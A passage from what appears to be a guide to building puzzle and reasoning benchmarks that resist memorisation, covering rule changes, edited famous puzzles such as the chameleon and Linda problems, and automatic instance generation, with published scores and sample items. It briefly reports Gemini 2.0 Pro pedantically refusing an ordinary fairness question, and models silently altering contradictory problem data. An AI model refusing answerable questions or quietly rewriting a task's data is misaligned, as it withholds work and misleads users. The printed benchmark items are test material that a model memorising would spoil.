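- If the smallest coin is even, take the even coins from largest to smallest, then the odd coins from smallest to largest. Every even coin after the first is a step down. The first odd coin follows the smallest coin of all, so it is a step up, and so are the rest (or they repeat a value, which odd coins may do).
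- If the largest coin is odd, take the odd coins from smallest to largest, then the even coins from largest to smallest. The first even coin follows the largest coin of all, so it is a step down.

For example, the coins 5, 8, 12 and 17 work in the order 5, 17, 12, 8. Without the 17, no order works, because 5 and 12 would both have to come first.

The textbook method therefore needs only a small change. The solver first sorts the coins from smallest to largest, then records in the table, for each total, whether the smallest and largest coins used so far are odd or even. This makes four entries per total instead of one, so the table has at most 836 entries for the target of 208 in one SearchBench instance.

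That instance has repeated even coins, including two 16s and five 2s. The second 16 needs a larger coin immediately before it, so the order 16, 17, 16 is valid, but two 16s with no larger coin between them are not. A full solution has to account for these repeats, so the rule still has some effect.

GPT-4 also interpreted the rule differently. Its program compared the first coin with zero, so it accepted only odd first coins and rejected valid pairs such as 12 followed by 4. The program still passed because the checks did not test its interpretation of the rule. A designer who adds a rule about consecutive choices should state how it applies to the first one.

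### Rules that need a longer memory

Some of the pathfinding rules have no effect in particular instances. In one traffic problem, the driver has to visit all three districts, which are horizontal bands covering rows 0 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 8. The driver starts in row 5, has to reach row 2 and moves one square at a time. Every possible route crosses the middle band, so an ordinary shortest-path program gives the right answer. In a harder instance, the driver starts in the middle band and has to reach the top one, so the rule requires a detour through the bottom band.

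Even then, the old algorithm still works if the states are redefined. A standard shortest-path program treats each square as a separate state. To handle the districts, it can treat each combination of a square and the districts visited so far as a state. Three districts give at most eight possible sets of visited districts per square, so a 15-by-15 map has at most 1,800 states. The same method handles the trampoline rule. On a nine-by-nine park with exactly three diagonal jumps, each state combines the current square with the number of jumps used so far, from zero to three, which makes 324 states.

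The city graph is a more serious change. Because the traveller may visit most cities only once, the program has to track which cities the traveller has already visited. A* still applies, but ten cities give up to 23,040 states, and each additional city more than doubles that number.

The more a new rule makes the solver remember about earlier steps, the more it tends to change the puzzle. If the solver only has to remember one number or a few yes-or-no facts, someone who knows the old algorithm can probably adapt it in a few lines of code. This guide is less useful for a model reasoning in text, which may fail on a trivial change if it overlooks the rule or applies it inconsistently.

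### HardcoreLogic: separating size, form and rules

SearchBench changes several things at once, so its scores can't show which change lowers performance. Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *HardcoreLogic*, sorted their changes by kind. They started from 1,389 conventional puzzles in ten games and built 5,250 altered ones.

Some alterations enlarge the search space by using bigger grids or fewer given cells. Others make the clues more interdependent or weaken them, for example by replacing "the dog owner lives immediately to the right of the footballer" with "somewhere to the right". A third group changes the puzzle's form, for example by replacing a Sudoku's digits with letters or its boxes with irregular regions. A fourth changes the rules, and a fifth makes the puzzle unsolvable.

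To check that the altered puzzles were harder, the researchers used a different measure for each kind. For puzzles with larger search spaces, they counted the possible ways to fill the grid, which is 2^N for a grid of 0s and 1s with N empty cells. For most games with changed clues or rules, they ran Z3, a general-purpose logic solver from Microsoft, and counted its decisions (points where it had to choose a branch) and conflicts (branches that led to a contradiction). For route puzzles, they counted the positions a shortest-path program had to examine.

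These counts would not detect new symbols, so for changes of form Liang and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The altered forms had higher perplexity than the originals, which supports the claim that they are unfamiliar. But perplexity measures only how improbable the text is, and an improbable string of symbols can encode a familiar puzzle.

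All 21 models that Liang and colleagues tested did worse on the altered puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open model gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025, did best. To separate the effects of the alterations, the researchers fitted a regression to the open models' results for each game. The table gives the estimated change in accuracy in percentage points. A dash means the game had no such alteration.

| Game | Larger search space | Harder clues | New form | New rule |
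|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binario (fill a grid with 0s and 1s) | −74 | −2 | – | – |
| Hitori (black out repeated numbers) | −43 | – | −4 | – |
| Sudoku | −39 | – | −23 | −14 |
| Crypto (decode a text) | −27 | – | – | – |
| Kakurasu (black out cells to match sums) | −26 | −12 | −8 | – |
| Minesweeper | −25 | – | 0 | −30 |
| Zebralogic (logic grids) | – | −34 | – | – |
| Navigation (find a shortest route) | – | −10 | – | −6 |
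| Skyscraper (place buildings by what is visible) | – | −2 | – | −4 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move disks between pegs) | – | – | −23 | – |

Increasing the board size lowered accuracy the most overall. When a benchmark changes the rules and enlarges the board together, most of the drop may therefore be unrelated to the new rules. Part of the loss on large grids may also come from models running out of tokens, since the open models had 32,768 tokens for reasoning and an unfinished attempt counted as wrong.

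The 14-point loss on Sudoku puzzles with new rules has a similar problem, because it includes the effect of emptier grids. The new rules require different digits along both main diagonals, forbid consecutive numbers in neighbouring cells, or ask for the highest possible score in one box. Liang and colleagues made sure that each puzzle had several solutions under the ordinary rules and only one under the new ones. This is a good precaution because it forces the solver to use the new rule. But to leave several solutions open, they had to remove more digits from the grids.

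Results on Skyscraper and Navigation barely changed. The researchers say the original Skyscraper puzzles were already so hard, and the Navigation puzzles so easy, that there was little room for a difference.

### Minesweeper with clusters

The most instructive rule change is in Minesweeper. In the ordinary game, the number in a cell is the number of mines in the eight surrounding cells. In the altered version, it is the number of clusters those mines form, where mines that touch, even at a corner, belong to the same cluster. For example, if there are mines directly above, above and to the right, and directly below, the ordinary number is 3. The new number is 2 because the upper two mines touch.

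This change breaks the first deductions that players learn. Suppose a cell shows 2 and has only two hidden neighbours, which are next to each other. Ordinarily both must be mines, but in the altered game this position is impossible because two touching mines would form one cluster. A 1 also no longer means a single mine, since it is the correct number even if all eight surrounding cells contain mines.

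A cluster number generally gives less information than an ordinary number, so Liang and colleagues had to open more cells to keep the solution unique. As a result, their solver needed fewer decisions than on the original puzzles. The models' accuracy still fell by about 30 points, more than the 25 points lost on larger boards with more mines, so the solver's decision count did not track how hard these puzzles were for the models. Replacing the digits with letters lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the drop.

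The researchers say that models must track which mines connect, and that this exceeds their "simple pattern-matching capabilities". That may be right, but the result fits at least two explanations. A model may revert to counting single mines because it has seen so much ordinary Minesweeper, or counting clusters may take more steps per cell, each with its own chance of error. A solver's decision count leaves out those extra steps because it includes only guesses, not the work of checking each clue. Testing people who had never played Minesweeper would help distinguish the two explanations. If they found clusters about as hard as single mines, habit would better explain the models' lower performance.

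Liang and colleagues also examined the causes of 50 wrong answers from each of four models, across all kinds of alteration. Three other models voted on the cause of each error, and people decided when all three disagreed. For gpt-oss-120b, 10% of the errors came from misunderstanding the puzzle and 8% from applying an unsuitable method. Factual slips (38%) and brute-force searches that became unmanageable (28%) were far more common. Kimi K2, the model whose accuracy fell most, misunderstood the puzzle in 22% of its errors and chose an unsuitable method in 14%. Both kinds of error were more frequent than on the conventional puzzles. Confusion about the rules therefore caused some failures, but it was a minor cause for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest open model.

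### Puzzles with no solution

Another way to make a memorised answer wrong is to make the puzzle unsolvable, so that the correct response is to say it has no solution. Liang and colleagues did this by giving a Sudoku an empty cell that no digit fits, by cutting every route to the destination, or by allowing the disks in the Tower of Hanoi to move only to the right.

A model can answer "unsolvable" for a bad reason. The researchers read 50 correct "unsolvable" answers from each of four models and checked whether the model had found a contradiction or just failed to find a solution. gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B usually gave a proper justification. MiniMax-M1, the weakest model overall, more often did not. A designer who includes unsolvable puzzles should mix them with solvable ones of similar difficulty and ask for the contradiction. Otherwise, a model that gives up easily will score well.

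### Sudoku variants made by people

A program can only generate variants of rules that someone has written into it, while human puzzle setters keep inventing new rules. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 puzzles by human setters. In one, every clue is false. In another, the solver has to find a rat's path to a cupcake through a maze with teleporters, and the digits along the path must obey a separate rule.

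Other puzzles combine familiar rules in a new way. In "Ascension", the digits along an arrow add up to the digit in its circle, and identical digits cannot be a chess knight's move apart. The grid starts empty, but these rules force five circled digits to increase from the lower left to the upper right. The second is the sum of three digits and has three larger ones after it, so it must be 6, and the three after it must be 7, 8 and 9. An expert found this opening in about four and a half minutes. None of the models that Seely and colleagues tested made any progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, interpreted the rules correctly but then guessed.

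In May 2025, the best model, o3-mini, solved 14% of the benchmark's puzzles. Most of those were four-by-four grids, and it solved 2.9% of the nine-by-nine puzzles. The newsletter Generative AI Art later reported that GPT-5 scored 33% overall, about twice the previous leader's score. In March 2026, another newsletter, The Aggregate Digest, reported that GPT-5 had the highest score on the nine-by-nine puzzles, 25.7%. Current models can probably do better.

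The 25.7% score on nine-by-nine puzzles represents 18 of the benchmark's 70 puzzles of that size. But 20 of the 70 are difficult ordinary Sudokus from the Japanese publisher Nikoli, so a model could in principle reach this score without solving any nine-by-nine variants. A benchmark that mixes ordinary and altered puzzles should give separate scores for each.

Some of the models' mistakes suggest that training on ordinary Sudoku interfered with solving the variants. The models sometimes claimed that a puzzle lacked information. An ordinary nine-by-nine Sudoku needs at least 17 given digits to have a unique solution, but variants often start with none. Seely and colleagues suspect that the models made these errors because variants are rare in training data.

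### Do changed rules guarantee novelty?

Seely and colleagues write that the unique constraints in Sudoku-Bench make memorisation infeasible. Sakana AI (2025), the company behind the benchmark, promises puzzles with reasoning requirements "that will not have been seen in other puzzles".

The claim about memorisation is doubtful, because the benchmark's puzzles also appear on Cracking the Cryptic, a popular YouTube channel whose hosts solve Sudoku variants and explain every step. Sakana AI has itself released over 2,000 hours of the channel's transcripts and about two million recorded solving actions for developers to train models on. Training on this material would expose a model to many of the setters' favourite tricks, and possibly to the solutions to some test puzzles.

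The claim about reasoning is harder to dismiss. Seely and colleagues argue that even familiar constraints can combine to require a tactic that nobody has used before, and "Ascension" is a good example. But they acknowledge that a program easily solves variants built from standard constraints such as arrows, including "Ascension", so their benchmark forbids tools. Only a solver who can't search quickly needs the clever opening, because a computer can solve the puzzle with an existing algorithm. Whether the reasoning is new therefore depends partly on which tools the solver may use, and a designer should specify them along with the rules.

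A designer might try to rule out shortcuts altogether, as *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does with VERITAS, a framework for testing whether AI search agents can search exhaustively. VERITAS relies on hash functions, which turn any text into a string of fixed length with no usable pattern. Suppose an agent must list all of a country's towns whose names have hashes beginning with two zeros. If the hash has 16 possible characters in each position, about one town in 256 qualifies, and a town's name, size or location gives no hint of whether it does. Checking a proposed town takes one calculation, but finding every town that qualifies requires going through the whole list.

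Wu and colleagues describe such constraints as impossible to optimise. This assumes that nobody finds a weakness in the hash function, which is a safe assumption in practice for good hash functions. The designer can also use a program to compile the complete list of answers, which human annotators could not do for a large search.

Even this constraint doesn't force a model to reason in a new way, because it rules out every clever method and leaves the old one of trying each possibility in turn. VERITAS therefore tests thoroughness well, but it is a poor model for a benchmark of insight. A puzzle that tests insight needs a shortcut for the solver to find, and that shortcut may reduce the puzzle to a problem someone has already solved.

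So a changed rule doesn't guarantee novelty, but a designer can catch the weakest changes before release:

- Try to undo the change by renaming, which exposes the number-tile puzzle as an ordinary 8-puzzle.
- Solve each instance with and without the new rule, and discard it if the old solution still works.
- Count the reachable positions on a small board, where a surprisingly low number can reveal something like the frozen letters.
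- Ask someone who knows algorithms to solve the altered puzzle by adapting a standard program, and note how much of the program has to change.

The last check shows only that one competent person didn't find a reduction, so one may still exist. It's also unclear how to interpret a reduction that a model finds by itself, since recognising an old problem behind new rules may count as reasoning too.

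Genuinely different rules also take a lot of work to create. Borazjanizadeh and colleagues say that creating new problem types was their main difficulty, since each needs an original design, a fast solver and a way to generate solvable instances. A designer with limited time may get more from three rule changes that pass these checks than from a dozen that only look different.

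## Editing a famous puzzle so that its known answer is wrong

Renaming a puzzle and changing its rules are meant to make memorised answers useless. A designer can also use those answers to detect recall, by changing a detail of a famous puzzle so that its known answer becomes wrong and leaving the rest of the text alone so that a model still recognises it. A model that answers from memory will then give the original answer, which the designer can look for. The altered puzzle is often easier than the original, so a lower score is hard to blame on difficulty.

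### How to write an unpuzzle

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues edited 97 well-known puzzles so that their known answers are wrong. They call the results unpuzzles because the edits remove the difficulty.

Their instructions are to start with a puzzle that every model can solve, preferably one whose answer is a number or a yes or no. The puzzle's author then makes the smallest edit that leaves an obvious solution and makes the old one unnecessary or wrong. The author checks that large models still use the old solution, and edits again if they don't.

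One example starts with 100 closed lockers and 100 people. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on. At the end, the 10 lockers numbered with perfect squares are open, because only squares have an odd number of divisors. In the edited version, or unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

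The instructions describe a new answer as ideal but don't require one. Requiring one would be better, because if the old answer is still correct, a model can recite it and get full marks.

### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Suppose a purple chameleon meets a yellow one. Both colours lose one member, so the difference between them stays the same. Maroon gains two, so its difference from each of the others changes by three. Every meeting works this way, so the difference between any two colours always changes by zero or three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would have no members and a difference of zero. Some pair of colours would therefore have to start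 with a difference that is a multiple of three, but the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4.

The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, so the island now starts with equal numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. The difference between them is zero, which is a multiple of three, so the old argument no longer rules out an all-maroon island. The new puzzle can be solved without that argument, because if each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, all 47 are maroon after 15 meetings.

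OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was flawed. It worked out a version of the old argument, found that an all-maroon island would be consistent with it, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. Such an argument can only rule results out, so being consistent with it doesn't prove that a result is possible. A designer who grades only final answers would miss the error.

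### What happens in a new setting

To check whether models could do the easy reasoning at all, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The solution is as easy as before, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for all 97 pairs and then for the 64 puzzles with a context-shifted version. A dash means the paper gives no score.

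| Model | Original (97) | Unpuzzle (97) | Original (64) | Unpuzzle (64) | New setting (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79 | 18 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 20 | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 28 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68 | 34 | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78 | 38 | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | – | – | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 48 | 67 | 55 | 63 |
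| DeepSeek-R1 | 88 | 60 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 87 | 60 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 63 | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o3 | 88 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

On the full set, every model did worse on the unpuzzles, by 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

The scores on the full set of 97 puzzles are not comparable with those on the subset of 64. o3 scored 88% on the full set and 73% on the 64 originals, but with 73% on those 64, it would reach only 82% overall even if it solved all of the other 33. Grading may explain the discrepancy, since people graded the full set, while the 64 puzzles have answers that a program can check.

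All nine models tested on the new settings scored 5 to 19 points higher there than on the unpuzzles. On average, their scores were 16 points lower on the unpuzzles than on the originals, and 11 points higher in the new settings than on the unpuzzles. This suggests that the models could often do the easy reasoning, but that the resemblance to a famous puzzle interfered.

The size of the effect is less certain, because o1 or a Gemini Flash model drafted each new setting, and the procedure kept a draft only if the same model then solved it. Authors had edited the unpuzzles until large models failed to solve them. These selection rules would produce some of the gain even if memory played no part. A fairer comparison would also put the original puzzles in new settings and keep every version, whether or not a model solves it.

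The written solutions are better evidence of memorization. Four annotators read eight models' solutions to the unpuzzles and looked for assumptions or steps carried over from the original puzzles. They found these in 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 solutions and in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Of o1's roughly 39 wrong answers, 32 contained them, and 22 of those consisted almost entirely of the original puzzle's solution.

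One of the 22 was based on the Linda problem, which describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist activist. The first is more likely, because a combination of two facts can't be more probable than one of them alone. The unpuzzle describes Linda as a feminist activist, and its second option is only that she is one. o1 still chose the bank teller and explained why combinations are less probable, although neither option was a combination. Bad reasoning about the new question alone would be unlikely to produce that mistake.

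### Phantom Recall and RoR-Bench

Phantom Recall, a benchmark by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, contains 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. The researchers reworded an altered puzzle if a model found a valid answer that they hadn't intended. Leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles, but the best of the 11 models tested, o3, scored 60% on the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54%. Five open models scored between 22% (Mistral) and 50% (Qwen).

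One variant alters a riddle about a condemned man who must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they have starved to death. In the variant, the lions have gone only three days without food and the fire is in a fireplace, so the correct answer in the key is the room with the fire. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions and said that three days without food would have killed or disabled them. The clumsy description of the fireplace makes the key debatable, but the models' reason is false and clearly comes from the original riddle.

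*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese. Seventeen annotators collected simple problems that leading models could solve, then altered a condition in each, changing as few words as possible. The altered problem had to require a different method from the original and have only one reasonable answer. Replacing one number with another did not count as a new method. Moderators checked every pair.

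In one problem, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a current of 3 km/h. It covers 8 × 18 = 144 km, and the return trip at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. The altered version says the boat drifts downstream, so it moves only at the speed of the current and covers 24 km. The return then takes 2 hours, but o1 answered 12.

The average score fell by 52 points between the original and the altered text problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, and o1, the best model on the altered problems, fell from 86% to 30%. Thirty-two of the altered text problems have no solution, and no model recognised this in more than 15% of them. On the image problems, many of which are based on optical illusions, the average score fell by 35 points, and GPT-4.5 fell from 91% to 18%. Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were especially likely to name the famous illusion in their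 answers.

### Could the model take the edit for a typing error?

A model might treat the edit as the user's typo in the famous puzzle. In one Phantom Recall variant, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They can't collide head-on, so the probability of a collision is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4, which is right if each ant picks a direction at random. One of them explicitly interpreted the phrase that way. This is a sensible guess, because picking clockwise isn't random if it is the only choice.

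Yan and colleagues tested this explanation by telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow the literal wording. Scores on the altered text problems rose by only 5 points on average, so the models' suspicion of typing errors probably explains a small part of the 52-point drop. It may matter more for some models, since o1's score rose from 30% to 41% and GPT-4.5's from 27% to 37%.

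But the warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%, partly because the model became pedantic. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the problem hadn't defined "fair". A designer who adds a warning should therefore use it with both the original and modified versions of each puzzle.

Examples helped somewhat more. o1 scored 44% when the prompt included five other altered problems with their answers, and 49% when it included the original problem, its solution and the warning. On the unsolvable problems, adding the warning and one unsolvable example raised GPT-4.5's score from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 3% to 11%. Some of that gain may come from guessing, because the example also shows that "no solution" is a possible answer.

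Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a longer prompt, which told models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions and standard interpretations, and check their answers. The five open models they tested gained between 5 and 10 points. The prompt combines warnings with general advice on solving problems, so the result doesn't show which part helped.

Recent models still silently correct problems in other settings. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave models engineering problems with contradictory data. In one family of problems, the answers from Anthropic's Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 matched the solution you get by ignoring one gauge reading.

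The best remedy is to choose edits that nobody would mistake for an error. "Drifts" is an ordinary word in a sensible sentence, while "randomly pick the clockwise direction" looks like a mistake. A benchmark can also allow answers that point out an odd detail, and count them separately from answers that repeat the old solution without comment.

### How people and newer models do

The riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues has both human solvers and models from 2026. On average, the models did far worse on the look-alikes without a trick than on the real riddles, while people did far better. The individual models differed widely:

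| Model | Real riddles | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% |

In 91% of their errors on the look-alikes, the models looked for a trick that wasn't there. People looked for a trick in 63% of the real riddles and 12% of the look-alikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 98% and 3%, respectively, so it distinguished the two better than people did. It could also recite as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so memorizing a riddle doesn't necessarily make a model misread the altered version.

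Looking for a trick may be rational, since nearly every text that reads like a riddle has one, but Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models didn't check whether this particular question needed one. That seems right, and Gemini's score shows that a model can make the check. The comparison slightly favors people, though, because each person saw three riddles of each kind, which could reveal that some had no trick, while the models received every riddle in a separate request.

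These models ran without extended reasoning, and older results are mixed on how much it would help. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o in Phantom Recall suggests that it would help a lot, but those are different models. Yan and colleagues tested the same models with and without extended reasoning. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the altered text problems fell from 27% to 25%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 21% to 24%. Later reasoning models may benefit more. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of altered puzzles, reports steady improvement, especially since o1.

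The same collection includes a reversed Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, one of three doors hides a car. After the contestant picks a door, a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching wins two times in three. In the reversed version, two doors hide cars and one hides a donkey, and the host reveals a car. The first pick is a car two times in three, so the contestant should stay. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) also tested a variant in which staying is correct, and several models still recommended switching.

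A related experiment found no sign of recall. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that each had other valid solutions besides the original. Three small open models chose the original solution at most 0.6 percentage points more often than a forecast based on search procedures, with a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points. Nobody knows whether those models had trained on the puzzles. The result may mean that models memorise an ordinary published puzzle much less well than a riddle with thousands of copies.

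### Ambiguous edits

A small edit can leave a puzzle with two reasonable answers, or with none where the author expected one. In a RoR-Bench problem that asks when two cars will meet, the cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive away from each other, so they never meet. The English translation says that they travel "in the opposite directions", which GPT-4.5 flagged as ambiguous because it also describes cars driving towards each other. Yan and colleagues then wrote a version in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. o1 still got it wrong, so ambiguity doesn't explain that failure.

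Other edits leave the old answer defensible. In a famous riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. Fascendini and colleagues changed three fish to four, and their answer key gives four people as the answer. But three people could also have one each and leave a fish over. The researchers scored all the riddles in two ways, once against a single answer and once accepting listed alternatives. Accepting alternatives raised people's score on the real riddles from 37% to 50%, but the main result held both times.

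cpldcpu has a puzzle labelled easy about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A says that B is a knave, and B says that A is a liar. If A is a knight, B is a knave and both statements fit. If A is a knave, B is a knight and they fit again. The solver has to say who is who, and can't. A short program that tries all four combinations would have caught this.

Human scores help show how common such problems are. People got 80% of the altered riddles right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86%, so most of those items must be clear enough. Neither Phantom Recall nor RoR-Bench reports human scores, although Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that models do significantly worse than people. In RoR-Bench, GPT-4o graded the answers and was instructed never to question the key. Yan and colleagues found the instruction necessary because the grader otherwise began to dispute the altered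 problems, but it also prevented the grader from reporting a faulty key.

### Keeping only the items that models fail

The last step in the instructions for unpuzzles is to edit again until large models fail, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model gets one edited puzzle in five wrong, more or less at random. If an author keeps only those failures, the model has failed every puzzle in the set, although it would solve four out of five similar ones. RoR-Bench adds a bias in the choice of original problems by using ones that leading models could solve, which makes the drop in scores after editing look larger.

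Selecting items that the models of the time got wrong can also exaggerate progress, because a later model with different weaknesses will tend to score higher even if it is no better at reading carefully. This could explain part of o3's lead on the unpuzzles.

The best defence of this selection is that a few good examples are enough to show that models sometimes recite old solutions. The Linda answer is convincing regardless of how the puzzle was found. Selection matters when someone uses the scores to estimate how often this happens, but it's probably not the main cause of the drops. Fascendini and colleagues describe no such filter, and the models they tested lost 34 points on average, close to the average loss of 36 points on the unpuzzles. The comparison is rough, since both the puzzles and the models differ.

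A designer can avoid most of the bias by writing all the edits first, having a few people check them, and keeping every edit that is clear, whether or not models fail it. If there is time to write only the hardest items, the designer can use one model to select them, report scores only for other models, and state how many edits were discarded. This only reduces the bias, because models from different developers are trained on much of the same text.

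## Generating and checking instances automatically

After choosing a rule change or an edit, designers usually generate the instances with a program. This is fast, but a mistake in the program can spoil every instance, so much of the effort of building a good generator goes into checks.

### The steps in order

```
for each seed:
    parameters = sample_parameters(seed)
    instance   = build(parameters, seed)
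    solutions  = solve(instance, stop_after = 2)

    if the solver ran out of time:         log it and skip
    if there is no solution:               skip, or label "unsolvable"
    if there are two solutions and the
       answer must be unique:              skip

    difficulty = measure(instance)
    key        = standard_form(instance)
    if key is already in the collection:   skip

    text = render(instance)
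    save seed, parameters, text, answer, difficulty, verifier_inputs
```

The seed is a number that fixes all the program's random choices, so anyone with the same code can rebuild the instance. This helps trace errors, but two people who leave the default seed in place will generate the same supposedly new puzzles.

The solver can stop at two solutions because two are enough to show that the answer isn't unique. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive, and the program must not label the instance unsolvable.

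A puzzle's standard form is the same for every disguised copy of it. For relabelled Sudokus, the program can rename the digits in order of first appearance. A grid whose first clues are 5, 3 and 7 and a copy whose first clues are 2, 9 and 4 will then both start with 1, 2 and 3.

### Two ways to build a Witness puzzle

A generator can build an instance at random and reject it if it has no solution, or start from a solution and build the puzzle around it. *Solving Witness Triangle Puzzles Faster with an Automatically Learned Predicate* (Stevens, Bulitko and Thue, 2023) uses both methods for a puzzle from the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a path along the lines of a grid from a start to a goal without visiting any point twice. Some squares contain one, two or three triangles, and the path must run along exactly that many of the square's sides.

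Their random generator picks a goal on the border, chooses up to half of the squares, puts one to three triangles in each and runs a solver. If the solver finds no path, the generator starts again. Their backward generator draws a random path, then picks some of the squares that the path touches and gives each one as many triangles as it has sides on the path. The path solves the puzzle by construction, so this generator needs no solver.

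Stevens and colleagues used the backward generator for their large puzzles, which are slow to solve. Their baseline search took about half a millisecond on an average 2×2 puzzle and 7.6 seconds on a 5×5 one. An 8×8 grid has around 10^15 possible paths between opposite corners, and even their improved search failed to solve some 8×8 puzzles within 30 minutes.

But the two methods produce different mixtures of puzzles, even on a grid of two squares, where only four paths lead from the bottom left corner to the top right.

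| Path | Sides of left square | Sides of right square |
|---|---|---|
| up, right, right | 2 | 1 |
| right, right, up | 1 | 2 |
| right, up, right | 2 | 2 |
| up, right, down, right, up | 3 | 3 |

Suppose only the left square gets triangles. One, two and three triangles all give a solvable puzzle, so the random generator produces each a third of the time. If the four paths are equally likely, the backward generator produces two triangles half the time, because two of the paths use two sides of the square. Working backwards therefore favours puzzles with more solutions, which may well be easier.

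Rejecting puzzles that have no solution also biases the set toward puzzles with fewer triangle squares, because each extra one makes it more likely that no path works. For a 5×5 puzzle, the random generator chooses between 1 and 12 such squares, or 6.5 on average. The 5×5 puzzles in the test set averaged 5.2, and rejection probably accounts for most of the difference.

A designer with a fast solver should probably prefer random building, since its bias is easier to describe. If the benchmark will compare scores by puzzle size, it is also better to use the same method for all sizes, because otherwise a lower score on large puzzles could come from the change in method. Neither generator checks for uniqueness, so a designer who needs unique solutions has to run a solver with either one.

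### Removing clues from a finished grid

Sudoku generators often start from a completed grid. The generator in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) picks one of the roughly 6.67 × 10^21 valid grids uniformly at random. It then goes through the 81 cells in random order and deletes each digit unless the deletion would allow a second solution. One pass is enough, because a clue that could not be deleted earlier still cannot be deleted once fewer clues remain.

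Checking after each clue deletion that a puzzle still has only one solution guarantees uniqueness but doesn't control difficulty. Giannoulis and colleagues found that the basic rules plus a single correct guess solve about 99.8% of such puzzles. *ClassicLogic* (Shahid and Rothe, 2026), which covers Sudoku and three related number puzzles, aims for a chosen difficulty by running two solvers after each deletion. A full solver checks that only one solution exists, and a limited solver, which knows only the strategies up to the target level, must find that solution. If either check fails, the clue is put back.

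If the limited solver solves a puzzle, the puzzle requires nothing harder than the target strategies, but easier ones might be enough. A designer who wants puzzles that need a certain strategy should also run a solver that lacks that strategy and keep only the puzzles it fails to solve.

Because clue removal is slow, Shahid and Rothe save each result as an abstract template. A second program fills the template with new values and then rotates it, reflects it or permutes its values. This can go wrong in several ways:

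- Swapping digits is harmless in Sudoku but not in KenKen, where marked groups of cells have to produce a given sum or product, or in Futoshiki, which has greater-than signs between cells.
- New values in an old layout can let in a second solution, so the full solver should check every finished instance.
- Rotated, reflected or relabelled copies of a puzzle are semantic duplicates, so the designer should assign whole templates to either the training set or the test set, and give the number of templates when stating the benchmark's size.

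### Keeping the unsolvable instances

A designer can keep instances that have no solution instead of rejecting them. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark with 39 problem types, such as placing queens on a chessboard or colouring a graph. A settings file lists the types, the range of each parameter, the number of instances and the seed. The program samples the parameters, and a solver then decides whether each instance is solvable. In the main release, 30.7% of the 329 instances have no solution.

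A program that always answers "unsolvable" would therefore score 30.7%. Without tools, three of the twelve models scored lower: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (24.9%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (18.5%) and Llama 3.3 70B (8.5%). GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 66.9%. Designers of any benchmark with unsolvable items should report this baseline beside the results.

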